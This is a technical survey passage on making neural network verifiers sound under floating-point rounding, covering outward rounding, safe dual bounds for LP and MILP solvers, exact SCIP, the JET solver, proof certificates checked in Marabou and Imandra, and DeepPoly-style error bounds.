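Randomly changing the weights, as Zombori and colleagues propose, makes one kind of solver error less likely but does not rule it out. To prevent its own rounding from producing a false proof, a verifier must compute lower bounds that are never above the true value and upper bounds that are never below it. Any property it reports as true then holds for the network computed in exact arithmetic. Rounding in the deployed network needs a separate analysis, which can build on these bounds.

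### Outward rounding

Suppose a unit has inputs z₁ and z₂ with weights 1.23 and −0.457, and, to keep the numbers short, the computer keeps three significant decimal digits. Earlier layers have given the bounds 2.01 ≤ z₁ ≤ 2.05 and 1.11 ≤ z₂ ≤ 1.14. Because z₁ has a positive weight and z₂ a negative one, the dot product is smallest when z₁ is smallest and z₂ is largest, and largest when z₁ is largest and z₂ is smallest.

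| Step | Lower bound, rounded down | Upper bound, rounded up |
|---|---|---|
| 1.23 · z₁ | 1.23 × 2.01 = 2.4723 → 2.47 | 1.23 × 2.05 = 2.5215 → 2.53 |
| −0.457 · z₂ | −0.457 × 1.14 = −0.52098 → −0.521 | −0.457 × 1.11 = −0.50727 → −0.507 |
| Sum | 2.47 − 0.521 = 1.949 → 1.94 | 2.53 − 0.507 = 2.023 → 2.03 |

The exact range is [1.95132, 2.01423], and the computed interval [1.94, 2.03] contains it. Rounding to nearest at every step would have given [1.95, 2.01], which excludes the largest values the unit can take.

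Outward rounding produces an interval that always contains the exact result but might not contain what the deployed network computes. In float32, a verifier that evaluates the earlier sum 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 from left to right gets [0, 2], while one that subtracts first gets [1, 1]. Both intervals contain the exact answer, 1, but the second excludes the 0 that a network returns when it adds from left to right.

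PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, uses outward rounding with zonotopes, shapes that keep some of the linear relations between units that intervals discard. Each operation returns two floating-point numbers, one on either side of the exact result (*Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, 2024). This sound mode runs only on CPUs, and users can switch it off for speed. PyRAT's entry in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) claims floating-point soundness and mentions fast GPU computation for larger ReLU networks, but users cannot have both together. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (Tsao and Talbot, 2026) attributes this to PyTorch, which the GPU version uses and which does not let programs choose the rounding direction.

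Outward rounding roughly doubles the arithmetic, since each operation produces two numbers. On a CPU, it also takes time to change the rounding direction, which is a processor setting. Tsao and Talbot blame frequent changes for PyRAT's slowness in sound mode, where it settled one of nine test problems with a limit of five minutes per problem. A verifier can avoid much of the switching by doing all the operations that round down before those that round up. It can also stay in upward mode throughout, because rounding a number down gives the same result as negating it, rounding up and negating again.

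NVIDIA's GPUs take the rounding direction from each instruction, so a verifier has no global setting to change. The fast matrix libraries round to nearest, so a sound verifier needs either its own matrix code with directed rounding, which *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* uses, or a standard library whose results it widens by the γ_n bound on dot-product error. The second option is sound only if the library computes ordinary dot products.

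### Certified radii and randomized smoothing

Some certifiers return a radius within which the prediction cannot change, and rounding can make that radius too large. For a linear classifier that predicts by the sign of w·x + b, the distance from x to the decision boundary is

R = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖

If the computed R is even slightly above the true distance, the certificate covers points on the wrong side of the boundary. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2024) reports such violations for linear classifiers, where the formula leaves no slack, and for neural networks with conservative certificates. Under the more lenient of two measures of perturbation size, the search found violations on more than half of random linear classifiers and in up to 15% of cases for a neural network. The paper's remedy is interval arithmetic, which for the formula above means rounding the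 numerator down, the norm up and the quotient down. Lipschitz certificates also need norms that are never underestimated.

Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the input many times and predicts the class that the network returns most often. If that class has probability at least p > ½ under the noise, the smoothed prediction is constant within a Euclidean distance of σ·Φ⁻¹(p) of the input, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The certifier estimates p by sampling, so the guarantee holds with a stated confidence.

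The randomized smoothing proof relies on the noisy versions of two nearby inputs overlapping heavily, so that no classifier can reliably tell which input a sample came from. This holds for real-valued noise, but in floating-point arithmetic each noisy sample is a rounded sum, and two inputs can produce sums that fall largely on different representable numbers. A classifier can then distinguish samples that the proof assumes are nearly indistinguishable. Voráček and Hein (2023), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics*, show an input with a certified radius of 1.26 and an adversarial example at distance 0.8. Rounding the radius down in its last digit would not fix an error of this size. Voráček and Hein change how the noise is generated so that the proof applies to the numbers actually used, assuming only access to fair coin flips. The corrected method ran at essentially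 the same speed and gave matching certificates on the standard classifiers they tested.

### Why optimisation solvers are a weak point

Complete verifiers often rely on a general-purpose solver for linear programs (LPs) or MILPs, and these solvers work with tolerances. Hoen and Gleixner (2024), in *Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming*, report that the open-source solver SCIP has a default feasibility tolerance of 10^-6, and that commercial solvers stop once the gap between their best solution and their bound falls to a threshold between 0.01% and 0.0001%.

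Tolerances also apply to variables that should be whole numbers. The MILP encoding of the toy network's first ReLU includes the constraint z₁ ≤ 4t, where t = 0 means the unit is inactive. If the solver treats t = 10^-6 as zero, z₁ can be as large as 4 × 10^-6 when it should be exactly 0. If the unit's upper bound were 10,000 instead of 4, the error could reach 0.01.

Errors of this kind let the solver consider points that the network cannot produce. They cause false alarms. A false proof requires an error in the other direction, and there are several places where one can arise:

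- Before the search, a step called presolve simplifies the problem, for instance by tightening the bounds on variables. If rounding makes a bound too tight, presolve removes valid points.
- The LP solver may declare a case infeasible when it has a solution.
- The computed lower bound for a case may be slightly too high, so that the solver discards a case that contains a violation.

Hoen and Gleixner measured how often such decisions are wrong by rechecking every leaf of SCIP's search tree, meaning every case the solver closed without splitting it further. They found that 0.0002% of the leaves were wrong across 57 easy problems and 0.0054% across 50 numerically difficult ones. The study used branch and bound without cutting planes (extra constraints that tighten the LP) and with only light presolve, so it does not measure errors from those sources.

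A single wrong leaf can still reverse the answer. On one difficult problem, SCIP wrongly classified one leaf out of 7,414 as infeasible and reported that the problem had no solution, although it has one. Reordering the variables and constraints produced the same error. If a verifier uses the solver to search for a counterexample, this error would make it report that a property holds when it does not.

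Tightening the tolerance to 10^-9 removed many of the errors in which SCIP had accepted slightly infeasible solutions. However, SCIP then had to explore more cases, some of which were numerically difficult, and some errors remained.

### Safe dual bounds

Neumaier and Shcherbina (2004), in *Safe bounds in linear and mixed-integer linear programming*, showed how to obtain a guaranteed bound from a solver's inexact output. Suppose the problem is to minimise c·x subject to Ax ≥ b, with each variable between known limits, so that x lies in a box. Along with its solution, an LP solver returns a list of multipliers y, one per constraint. For any y ≥ 0 and any permitted x,

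c·x = y·(Ax) + (c − A^T y)·x ≥ y·b + min over the box of (c − A^T y)·x

The inequality holds because Ax ≥ b and y is not negative. The minimum over the box is easy to compute, since each variable with a positive coefficient takes its lower limit and each with a negative coefficient takes its upper limit. The argument does not require y to be optimal or even accurate.

For example, take the problem

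minimise x₁ + x₂ subject to x₁ + 2x₂ ≥ 2, with x₁ and x₂ in [0, 2].

The optimum is 1, at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, and the exact multiplier is 0.5. Suppose the solver returns y = 0.501. Then y·b = 1.002, and the remaining coefficients are 1 − 0.501 = 0.499 for x₁ and 1 − 1.002 = −0.002 for x₂. Over the box, these terms sum to at least 0.499 × 0 − 0.002 × 2 = −0.004, so the bound is 1.002 − 0.004 = 0.998, which is valid but slightly weaker than the optimum. A solver that ignored the small negative coefficient would report 1.002, which is above the true minimum.

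A program must still evaluate the formula with outward rounding, but this takes little time. Keil's *Verified Linear Programming* reports that it takes on the order of n² operations when all variables have finite limits. The same formula can confirm that a case is infeasible. With c set to zero, the objective is 0 for every x, so a positive lower bound proves that no permitted x exists.

The bound loses precision in proportion to the leftover coefficients and the width of the box. Neumaier and Shcherbina therefore restrict their guarantee to problems whose variables have rigorous limits of reasonable size. The method suits neural networks well because the verifier already computes limits for every unit. In Hoen and Gleixner's study, floating-point checks, mostly safe bounds, confirmed 93.76% of the leaves in the easy set and 99.69% in the difficult set. For the easy problems with unbounded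 variables, they confirmed only 65.18%, and most of the remaining leaves needed an exact LP solver. *Valid Linear Programming Bounds for Exact Mixed-Integer Programming* describes an alternative that repairs the multipliers and is faster than solving a sequence of exact LPs.

The formula is short, but the 2004 paper printed it with sign errors. Guilbeau, Hossain and colleagues reported them in *A Review of Computation of Mathematically Rigorous Bounds on Optima*, having found them after their own optimisation software produced contradictory results. More than 30 works had cited the 2004 paper without reporting the errors. On a small portfolio problem with an optimum of −18,000, the printed formula gave an invalid lower bound of −3,022.57, while the corrected one gave −18,962.81. Guilbeau and colleagues recommend computing the bound directly in interval arithmetic, which is simpler and more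 accurate than the hand-written rounding scheme.

A safe bound for the LP does not help if the LP misrepresents the network. The number 4 in z₁ ≤ 4t comes from interval arithmetic on the previous layer. If rounding reduced it to 3.9999998, the constraint would exclude an input the network can receive. Jia and Rinard therefore also require all the arithmetic that builds the MILP to be conservative. They considered this approach more feasible than exact solving but noted in 2020 that nobody had applied either to neural networks.

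### Fast search with a sound final bound

The safe dual bound lets a solver search for good multipliers in fast, inexact arithmetic, because only the final evaluation of the bound has to be sound. Modern bound propagation has the same structure.

*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses gradient-based optimisation on a GPU to choose the slopes of the lower lines that CROWN draws under undecided ReLUs. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) adds a multiplier for each ReLU whose sign the branch-and-bound search has fixed, and proves that the bound is valid for every non-negative choice of multipliers. In both cases, an inaccurate optimiser weakens the bound but does not make it false.

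The toy network shows this if its output is z₁ + z₂ instead of −z₁ − z₂. With slopes a₁ and a₂,

z₁ + z₂ ≥ a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ = (a₁ − a₂)(x₁ + x₂) ≥ −4|a₁ − a₂|

Equal slopes give the exact minimum, 0. If the optimiser stops at 0.5 and 0.501, the bound is −0.004, which is still correct.

But these proofs assume real arithmetic, so they justify the inexact search but not an inexact final evaluation. For the final pass to be sound, the slopes must lie between 0 and 1, and the multipliers must not be negative. The limits l and u on each ReLU's input must also be sound, because they determine whether the verifier treats the unit as undecided. The upper line can have any slope s if its intercept is at least as large as both −s·l and u − s·u, each rounded up. Back-substitution also rounds the coefficients at every layer. The verifier can handle this as the safe dual bound does, by multiplying the largest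 possible error in each coefficient by the largest absolute value the unit can take.

A single sound pass takes little compute compared with the many optimisation steps before it. But branch and bound needs a sound pass for every case it discards, so the relative overhead depends on how many steps the optimiser runs on each case.

### Exact MILP solving

Since version 10, SCIP has had a mode that solves MILPs exactly by combining exact and floating-point arithmetic (Hojny, Besançon et al., 2025, *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0*). It reads the problem as rational numbers and presolves it in exact arithmetic with all tolerances set to zero. During the search, it solves LPs in floating point and derives safe dual bounds from the results. It calls an exact LP solver only when those bounds fail or at selected points, such as when a bound is close to the value at which SCIP would discard the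 subproblem. The mode can also record its reasoning for a separate program to check.

Hojny and colleagues compared SCIP's exact mode with its floating-point mode on a standard collection of MILPs, with a two-hour limit per run. The reduced version in the table is floating-point SCIP without the features that the exact mode lacks.

| Version of SCIP | Cases solved | Mean time on cases that all three solved |
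|---|---|---|
| Exact | 161 | 798 s |
| Floating-point, reduced | 235 | 223 s |
| Floating-point, default | 342 | 118 s |

On the cases that all three versions solved, the exact mode took 3.6 times as long as the reduced version and 6.8 times as long as the default. On all cases that at least one version solved, it took 10.8 times as long as the default. The true difference is larger, because many exact runs ended at the time limit. Hojny and colleagues estimate that exactness slows the solver by a factor of 3 to 4 when both versions have the same features, so much of the slowdown comes from features that the exact mode lacks.

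Developers have been adding those features. *Certified Constraint Propagation and Dual Proof Analysis* (2024) added sound versions of constraint propagation and dual proof analysis, which reduced the running time by 23.4%. Directed rounding makes the added inequalities weaker than their floating-point counterparts. *Safe and Verified Gomory Mixed Integer Cuts in a Rational MIP Framework* (2023) found that sound cutting planes are also weaker, but that they improve the bounds nearly as much as ordinary cuts do, relative to the solver's starting point.

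SCIP's exact mode explores more cases partly because it must completely close the gap between its best solution and its bound. A neural network verifier only has to determine whether the smallest margin is positive, so it can stop as soon as a safe bound exceeds zero. The slowdown on verification problems could therefore be smaller, but Hojny and colleagues warn that it varies greatly between problems.

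### Interval constraint solving on GPUs

Tsao and Talbot propose a solver, JET, that uses no LPs or MILPs. It treats the network, the input region and the negated property as constraints on real variables. JET keeps an outward-rounded interval for every variable and narrows these intervals by propagating constraints forwards from the inputs and backwards from the negated property. If an interval becomes empty, the current input box contains no counterexample. Otherwise JET tests the box's midpoint as a possible counterexample, splits the widest input interval in half and repeats. It returns "unknown" if it has found no counterexample and some boxes remain undecided at a width of 10^-6.

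ReLU needs no 0-or-1 variable here, because JET can apply "maximum of 0 and h" directly to an interval. Splitting the input ranges also tightens the interval bounds somewhat. On the toy network, plain intervals gave y ≥ −8, but after each input range was halved once, they gave y ≥ −4 on all four parts. However, if every range is halved once, the number of parts doubles with each added input, so a 28 × 28 image would have 2^784 parts.

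The researchers tested JET and four other verifiers on nine problems from a VNN-COMP benchmark, with five minutes for each. To test the proof methods themselves, they switched off the preliminary counterexample searches that several tools run. αβ-CROWN combines the CROWN bounds with branch and bound, NeuralSAT uses a MILP solver, and Marabou is an SMT-based successor to Reluplex.

| Verifier | Correct proofs | Correct counterexamples | False proofs | No verdict |
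|---|---|---|---|---|
| αβ-CROWN, CPU | 0 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| αβ-CROWN, GPU | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| NeuralSAT, CPU and GPU | 2 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| PyRAT, CPU, sound mode | 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| PyRAT, GPU | 1 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Marabou, CPU | 0 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| JET, CPU and GPU | 0 | 2 | 0 | 7 |

Tsao and Talbot conclude that JET is sound and that ignoring rounding errors leads other tools to false conclusions. JET produced no proofs in the experiment, so the experiment could not have revealed a false one, and the argument for its soundness rests on its design. The false proofs from αβ-CROWN and PyRAT are real failures, but Tsao and Talbot did not separate rounding from other possible causes, such as programming errors. αβ-CROWN gave no wrong answers on this benchmark in the competition itself, where it used different settings and searched for counterexamples first.

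Their evidence against MILP solvers is weaker. On a system of equations with sines and cosines, Gurobi returned values outside the guaranteed intervals of IBEX, an interval solver. The discrepancies were around 10^-14, far below MILP solvers' tolerances, and the problem was not a MILP and did not involve a neural network. The example confirms that Gurobi's solutions are approximate but does not show a wrong verdict.

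Sound solver-based verification at GPU speed is still an open problem. Bound propagation with directed rounding already runs on GPUs, but it is incomplete, and the MILP solvers usually added to make it complete reintroduce numerical errors. JET combines sound arithmetic with branching on a GPU, but it reached no verdict on any of the medium or large problems, although each of those networks has only one hidden layer. Tsao and Talbot attribute this to loose intervals and to the way JET breaks each weighted sum into many constraints on three variables. They plan to replace the intervals with shapes that capture relations between units. Another option is to keep the optimised bounds of the CROWN family and add a sound final pass for every discarded case. The solver literature suggests that such a pass would add little running time, but how much it would add on a GPU, where thousands of cases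 run in parallel, is unknown.

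## Proofs that an independent program can check

Even with sound arithmetic, a verifier can give a wrong verdict if its code has bugs. A mature verifier is a large program, and *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* describes a direct proof of its correctness as close to infeasible. The verifier can instead record its reasoning in a proof certificate, which a much smaller program, the checker, replays. A faulty argument should fail this check, so the user has to trust only the checker, and the verifier can use fast floating-point arithmetic and even contain bugs.

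A user can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but checking a "true" verdict requires a proof. When Isac, Barrett and colleagues wrote *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), they knew of no earlier neural network verifier that produced proofs for such verdicts.

### The Farkas lemma

Once a verifier has fixed every relevant ReLU as active (output equal to input) or inactive (output zero), only linear constraints remain. It then has to show that they have no common solution. Let v be the list of all variables: the network's inputs, the input and output of each unit, and the network's outputs. The constraints take the form

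Av = 0 and l ≤ v ≤ u

where each row of A is one equation. The version of the Farkas lemma that Isac and colleagues use states that exactly one of the following holds:

- Some v satisfies all the constraints.
- There is a list of weights w, one per equation, such that w·(Av) < 0 for every v between l and u.

Such weights prove that no solution exists, because a solution would make Av zero and therefore w·(Av) zero. A solver has to find the weights, but a checker can then verify them with only a weighted sum. It adds up the equations with the given weights, inserts the upper bound of each variable with a positive coefficient and the lower bound of each variable with a negative one, and tests whether the total is below zero. This calculation is the safe dual bound with a zero objective.

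In the toy network, x₁ and x₂ lie in [−2, 2], h₁ = x₁ + x₂, h₂ = −x₁ − x₂ and y = −z₁ − z₂. To prove y > −5, the verifier has to rule out y ≤ −5. Suppose the first ReLU is active and the second inactive, so z₁ = h₁ and z₂ = 0. Two of the equations are then

x₁ + x₂ − h₁ = 0 and h₁ + y = 0

With weights 1 and 1, h₁ cancels and the sum is x₁ + x₂ + y = 0. But x₁ ≤ 2, x₂ ≤ 2 and y ≤ −5, so the left-hand side is at most −1 and cannot equal 0.

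The weights don't have to be exact. If the solver returns 1 and 0.999, the left-hand side becomes x₁ + x₂ − 0.001h₁ + 0.999y. Since h₁ ≥ 0 in this case, it is at most 2 + 2 − 0 − 4.995 = −0.995, and the proof is still valid. Rounding in the solver invalidates a proof only if the contradiction has a small margin or the weights are badly wrong, and a checker that uses exact arithmetic then rejects the proof.

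### From case splits to a proof tree

A full proof has to cover every combination of active and inactive ReLUs. The toy network has four:

| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Combined equation | Largest left-hand side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Inactive | x₁ + x₂ + y = 0 | −1 |
| Active | Active | y = 0 | −5 |
| Inactive | Active | −x₁ − x₂ + y = 0 | −1 |
| Inactive | Inactive | y = 0 | −5 |

The certificate arranges these cases as a tree. The root holds the original query, each branching point splits on one ReLU, and each leaf holds the weights that prove a contradiction. The checker walks through the tree, confirms that every split covers both states of a ReLU in the query, updates the bounds and repeats the calculation at each leaf.

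Real verifiers avoid many splits by tightening bounds. In the toy example, if the first ReLU is active, then h₁ ≥ 0, so h₂ ≤ 0 and the second ReLU is inactive. The step from h₂ ≤ 0 to z₂ = 0 depends on the ReLU, so a weighted sum of linear equations cannot prove it. The certificate records this step as a lemma, which contains the weights that prove h₂ ≤ 0 and the name of a ReLU rule from a fixed list. With one lemma on each side of the first split, the proof needs two leaves instead of four.

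### Proof production in Marabou

Isac and colleagues added certificates to Marabou. Its simplex solver works by adding multiples of equations to one another, so Marabou can record the multiples used to form each new equation. A run may tighten bounds many thousands of times, and storing a separate proof for each step would take too much memory. Marabou instead keeps two lists of multiples per variable, one for its current lower bound and one for its current upper bound, and overwrites them as the bounds improve.

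The test used the 45 aircraft networks with four properties each. Marabou proved 113 of the 180 queries, and their proof trees had over 1.46 million leaves in total. The checker rejected 77 leaves, or about 0.005%. The rejected leaves were spread over 16 proofs, so only 97 of the 113 passed completely. Most of the 16 had very few rejected leaves, though one had many.

Isac and colleagues gave the 77 rejected leaves to cvc5, a general SMT solver with more reliable arithmetic. It took under 20 seconds per leaf to confirm that none had a solution, so Marabou's conclusions about these leaves were right even though the proofs were flawed. This suggests using a fast verifier for most of the work and a slow, precise solver for the few leaves whose proofs are rejected.

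Producing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them took less time than solving the queries. The experiments ran without the bound-tightening methods that could not yet produce proofs, so the full overhead may be higher. Marabou simplified each query before it began recording the proof, and the proofs do not cover that step. The checker was a C++ program that used floating-point arithmetic, so a leaf that passed was not strictly proved.

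### The checker verified in Imandra

In 2025, Desmartin and colleagues addressed this last weakness with a checker written in Imandra, which is both a programming language and a theorem prover. The code they proved correct is the code that runs, and it uses exact arithmetic. They proved that if the checker accepts a proof tree, the constraints at its root have no solution. The proof works upwards from the leaves. At a leaf, the Farkas weights rule out a solution. At a split, any solution of the parent must also satisfy one of the two branches, and the proof has already ruled out solutions for both.

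They tested the checker on two sets of small networks:

| | Vehicle collisions (137 ReLUs) | Robot navigation (32 ReLUs) |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs checked | 276 | 180 |
| Mean time for Marabou to solve the query | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| Mean time for the C++ checker | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
| Mean time for the Imandra checker | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

Both checkers accepted all 456 proofs. The Imandra checker took nearly five times as long as Marabou took to solve the queries, and roughly 900 to 8,000 times as long as the C++ checker. Desmartin and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to exact arithmetic and to storing vectors as lists, which are better suited to proofs than to fast calculation.

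The perfect acceptance rate is weak evidence about harder problems. The test left out 50 proofs of 5 MB or more and ran without the ReLU lemmas, which Marabou needs for larger networks. The Imandra code includes the rules for these lemmas, but Desmartin and colleagues have not yet proved them sound. The theorem also starts from a list of constraints, so a mistake in translating the network file into constraints would go unnoticed.

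### Proof size

Certificates can exhaust a computer's memory even for the small aircraft networks. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) found that Marabou's proofs for these networks contained 302,021 lists of weights on average, counting both leaves and lemmas. Of the 180 queries, 57 failed because they needed more than 16 GB of memory.

Most of the lists belonged to lemmas that the final proof did not need. The calculation at a leaf uses at most one bound per variable, so a program can identify the lemmas that supplied those bounds, along with all the lemmas they depend on, and delete the rest. This step alone eliminated the memory failures and raised the number of proved queries from 82 to 107.

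A further step removes lemmas that a contradiction does not need. If the sum at a leaf stays negative when the program replaces a tightened bound with the original, looser one, the program can drop the lemma for the tightened bound. The table shows the effect of both steps on the aircraft networks and a digit classifier.

| | Aircraft (300 ReLUs) | Digits (1,750 ReLUs) |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of weights, before | 302,021 | 49,202 |
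| Lists of weights, after | 52,890 | 8,820 |
| Checking time, before | 66 s | 1,633 s |
| Checking time, after | 8 s | 266 s |

Across six benchmarks, the best version of the method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time. On the digit classifier, checking the original proofs took longer than finding them, even with Marabou's own checker. The six benchmarks included every VNN-COMP benchmark on which the proof-producing version of Marabou scaled reasonably well, so the digit classifier roughly indicates the current limit. The MILP verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, which produces no certificates, has handled networks with over 100,000 ReLUs.

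Each list has one weight per equation, and Marabou uses about two equations per ReLU, so the lists get longer as networks grow. At 8 bytes per weight, the average unshrunk aircraft proof would take up roughly 1.5 GB, and the same number of lists for a network with 100,000 ReLUs would take up roughly 480 GB. Many weights are zero and need no storage, but the number of leaves can also grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs. No proof format is likely to avoid this growth in the worst case. As Isac and colleagues point out, if every "true" verdict had a proof of polynomial size, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

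Certificates may be much smaller in typical cases. With CROWN bounds, a certificate for one leaf could contain only the slopes and multipliers, which are a few numbers per ReLU. The checker would recompute the bound from them, so it would have more to calculate. Isac and colleagues list proofs for bound propagation as future work for Marabou, because the checker would also need a proof that each pair of lines encloses its activation function.

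### Binarized networks

Certified verification works much better for binarized neural networks, in which every unit takes one of two values. A solver can treat such a network as a logic problem, with no real numbers to round. Earlier certified methods translated each unit into many logical clauses or into inequalities over 0-or-1 variables. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) instead presents a solver and a proof checker that handle the units directly.

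On a set of robustness problems, their method was 9 times as fast as earlier certified methods and produced fully certified answers for 99% of the queries, compared with 62% for the best alternative. When estimating how many inputs satisfy a given condition, it was 218 times as fast, and the share of fully certified answers rose from 4% to 86%. The method applies only to binarized networks, but these gains suggest that a checker for ordinary networks could also benefit from built-in rules for whole units. Each added rule would, however, be more code to trust.

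### Verifying the certifier itself

If a certification method is simple enough, researchers can prove the whole program correct and do without a certificate for each answer. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, did this for Lipschitz certification, using Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. They had found several faults in the certifier that Leino and colleagues had published:

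- A bug made some Lipschitz constants far too small. For one digit classifier, the program reported a verified robust accuracy of 98.42% at a Euclidean distance of 1.58, but Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the certified test images.
- The program certified any output whose scores were all equal, at any distance.
- Rounding could reduce the Lipschitz constant of a network with tiny weights to zero.
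- The program estimated spectral norms by power iteration, which approaches the true value from below.

The first two are ordinary programming errors, which outward rounding would not have prevented. The last is a design fault that would remain in exact arithmetic. Power iteration repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose and measures how much the matrix stretches the result. The matrix cannot stretch any vector by more than its spectral norm, so stopping early gives an underestimate. For example, a matrix that doubles one coordinate and leaves the other unchanged has norm 2, but the first two estimates starting from the vector (1, 1) are 1.58 and 1.96.

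*Lipschitz Thinking* recommends Gram iteration as a remedy, which approaches the norm from above. It repeatedly multiplies the matrix by its own transpose, takes the square root of the sum of squared entries, and then takes a further root to undo the multiplications. Each result is an upper bound on the norm, and the successive bounds for the same example are 2.24, 2.03 and 2.001. Tobler and colleagues also adopted a method with guaranteed upper bounds and proved their implementation correct. Their method is slower than power iteration, but the certifier runs it only once per network.

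Tobler and colleagues proved that if their program receives the network's exact output for an input and certifies it at distance ε, the network predicts the same class for all inputs within ε of that input. This approach doesn't require storing a proof tree, but they cite an estimate that proving a program correct takes about ten times as much work as writing it, which they consider prohibitive for more complex verifiers. A verified Lipschitz certifier also rejects many robust inputs that a complete verifier could prove robust.

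### Proofs that account for rounding

Neither approach yet covers a network's actual implementation. Isac and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers assume an ideal mathematical network and that modelling a specific implementation remains a challenge.

The problem in Tobler and colleagues' certifier starts with the output vector. The theorem assumes this vector is exact, but a deployed network has already rounded it. Murray, who found the false certificates described earlier, has since developed a version that accounts for rounding, with proofs in the proof assistant Rocq.

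The Farkas lemma itself can accommodate rounding. In float32, the toy network's first equation becomes

x₁ + x₂ + e − h₁ = 0, with |e| ≤ 4u

because |x₁ + x₂| is at most 4 and the relative error of the addition is at most u. The constraint is still linear, so the checker treats e as another variable with known bounds. In the case worked out above, the largest left-hand side rises from −1 to about −1 + 2.4 × 10^-7, and the contradiction holds. A certificate for a real network would need one such error variable for each unit, along with the following:

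- a description of the deployment environment, including the number format, the rounding rule and the permitted summation orders and convolution algorithms;
- a bound on each error variable, derived from bounds on the unit's inputs that already include the errors of earlier layers;
- a proof that no operation overflows;
- the rule for ties between classes.

The error variables would lengthen the proof only moderately, since each list of weights has one entry per equation and the number of equations stays the same. But the verifier has to include these variables before it shrinks the proof, because the shrinking method of Isac and colleagues removes lemmas by giving up slack that may be needed to absorb rounding.

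A format of this kind also requires a formal definition of what each operation in the network computes, which ONNX lacks. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) provides one in the proof assistant Lean. It represents a network as a graph of operations, and the same graph can define a function on real numbers, float32 numbers or intervals. Lean checks certificates from outside verifiers, including CROWN-style bounds, against this graph. The formal definition also helps with errors unrelated to rounding. For example, if the exported network pads images differently from the deployed one, a certificate may be valid for the wrong computation.

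TorchLean's float32 interpretation assigns one result to each input. Like the network theories of VNN-LIB 2.0, it therefore suits only a proof about one execution. George and colleagues also leave the GPU code outside the proof and treat it as an explicit assumption. A certificate based on their definitions would apply to a GPU run only if someone also showed that the GPU code computes the same float32 results or stays within the error bounds the certificate allows.

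## Adding rounding error to layer-by-layer bounds

Bound propagation can account for a network's rounding error, as the error variable does when it extends a Farkas proof to a float32 network. At each layer, the verifier widens its bounds by the most that the network's own rounding could change the result, then carries the wider bounds forward. For neural networks, this approach goes back to DeepZ (2018) and DeepPoly (2019), both by Gagandeep Singh and colleagues. DeepZ propagates zonotopes, and DeepPoly propagates the affine bounds described earlier. Murray counts both among the few verifiers that are sound for a network's floating-point execution.

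### One unit with and without rounding

Take a unit that computes

h = w₁z₁ + … + w_n z_n + b

In exact arithmetic, DeepPoly can use this expression as both the lower and the upper bound on h. Let ĥ be the value the network actually computes. With the bias as one more term, the dot-product error bound gives

w·z + b − E ≤ ĥ ≤ w·z + b + E

with E = γ_{n+1} (|w₁||z₁| + … + |w_n||z_n| + |b|)

plus a negligible term for subnormal results. This E covers every summation order. DeepPoly instead adds a term for each operation, which gives a tighter bound if the order is known.

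The rounding error depends on the size of the inputs. A zonotope describes each unit as a centre plus a weighted sum of error symbols, each between −1 and 1, so the verifier can record the rounding error by adding one more symbol with weight E. With affine bounds, it can instead widen the coefficients, replacing each w_i with a small interval around w_i. The error is then still expressed in terms of z_i, and the verifier can calculate its effect only after substituting back to the input.

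The earlier three-digit example of outward rounding shows the effect, with weights 1.23 and −0.457, z₁ in [2.01, 2.05] and z₂ in [1.11, 1.14]. With three significant decimal digits and rounding to nearest, each operation has a relative error of at most 0.005. In the table, each intermediate result is therefore multiplied by 0.995 or 1.005, whichever makes the bound wider, and the entries are rounded outward to four decimals.

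| Step | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1.23 · z₁ | 2.4723 × 0.995 → 2.4599 | 2.5215 × 1.005 → 2.5342 |
| −0.457 · z₂ | −0.52098 × 1.005 → −0.5236 | −0.50727 × 0.995 → −0.5047 |
| Sum before rounding | 1.9363 | 2.0295 |
| Sum after rounding | 1.9363 × 0.995 → 1.9266 | 2.0295 × 1.005 → 2.0397 |

The exact network's outputs lie in [1.95132, 2.01423]. At z₁ = 2.01 and z₂ = 1.14, the three-digit network computes 2.47 − 0.521 = 1.949 and rounds it to 1.95, below the exact minimum. A verifier that ran in float64 with correct outward rounding would report a lower bound of about 1.95132 and miss this output. The interval with rounding terms, [1.9266, 2.0397], includes it.

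The verifier must still round outward, because it has to evaluate the rounding terms in floating point too. Tsao and Talbot note that DeepZ, DeepPoly and their GPU successor all use outward rounding.

The error bound also assumes that nothing overflows. The verifier can check this by confirming that |w₁||z₁| + … + |w_n||z_n| + |b|, increased by its own rounding error, stays below the largest finite number in the format, since no partial sum can exceed that total. An interval for ĥ is not enough, because a partial sum can be much larger than the final sum.

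### GPUPoly

GPUPoly, the verifier in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, runs the DeepPoly analysis on a GPU. Back-substitution suits a GPU because it is a chain of matrix products. GPUPoly puts the bounds for all units of a layer into one coefficient matrix, with one row per bound. To cross a layer, it multiplies this matrix by the layer's weight matrix, or by the matrix of relaxation slopes if the layer is a ReLU. At the input, it multiplies the result by the box of permitted inputs. The GPU can process all the rows in parallel.

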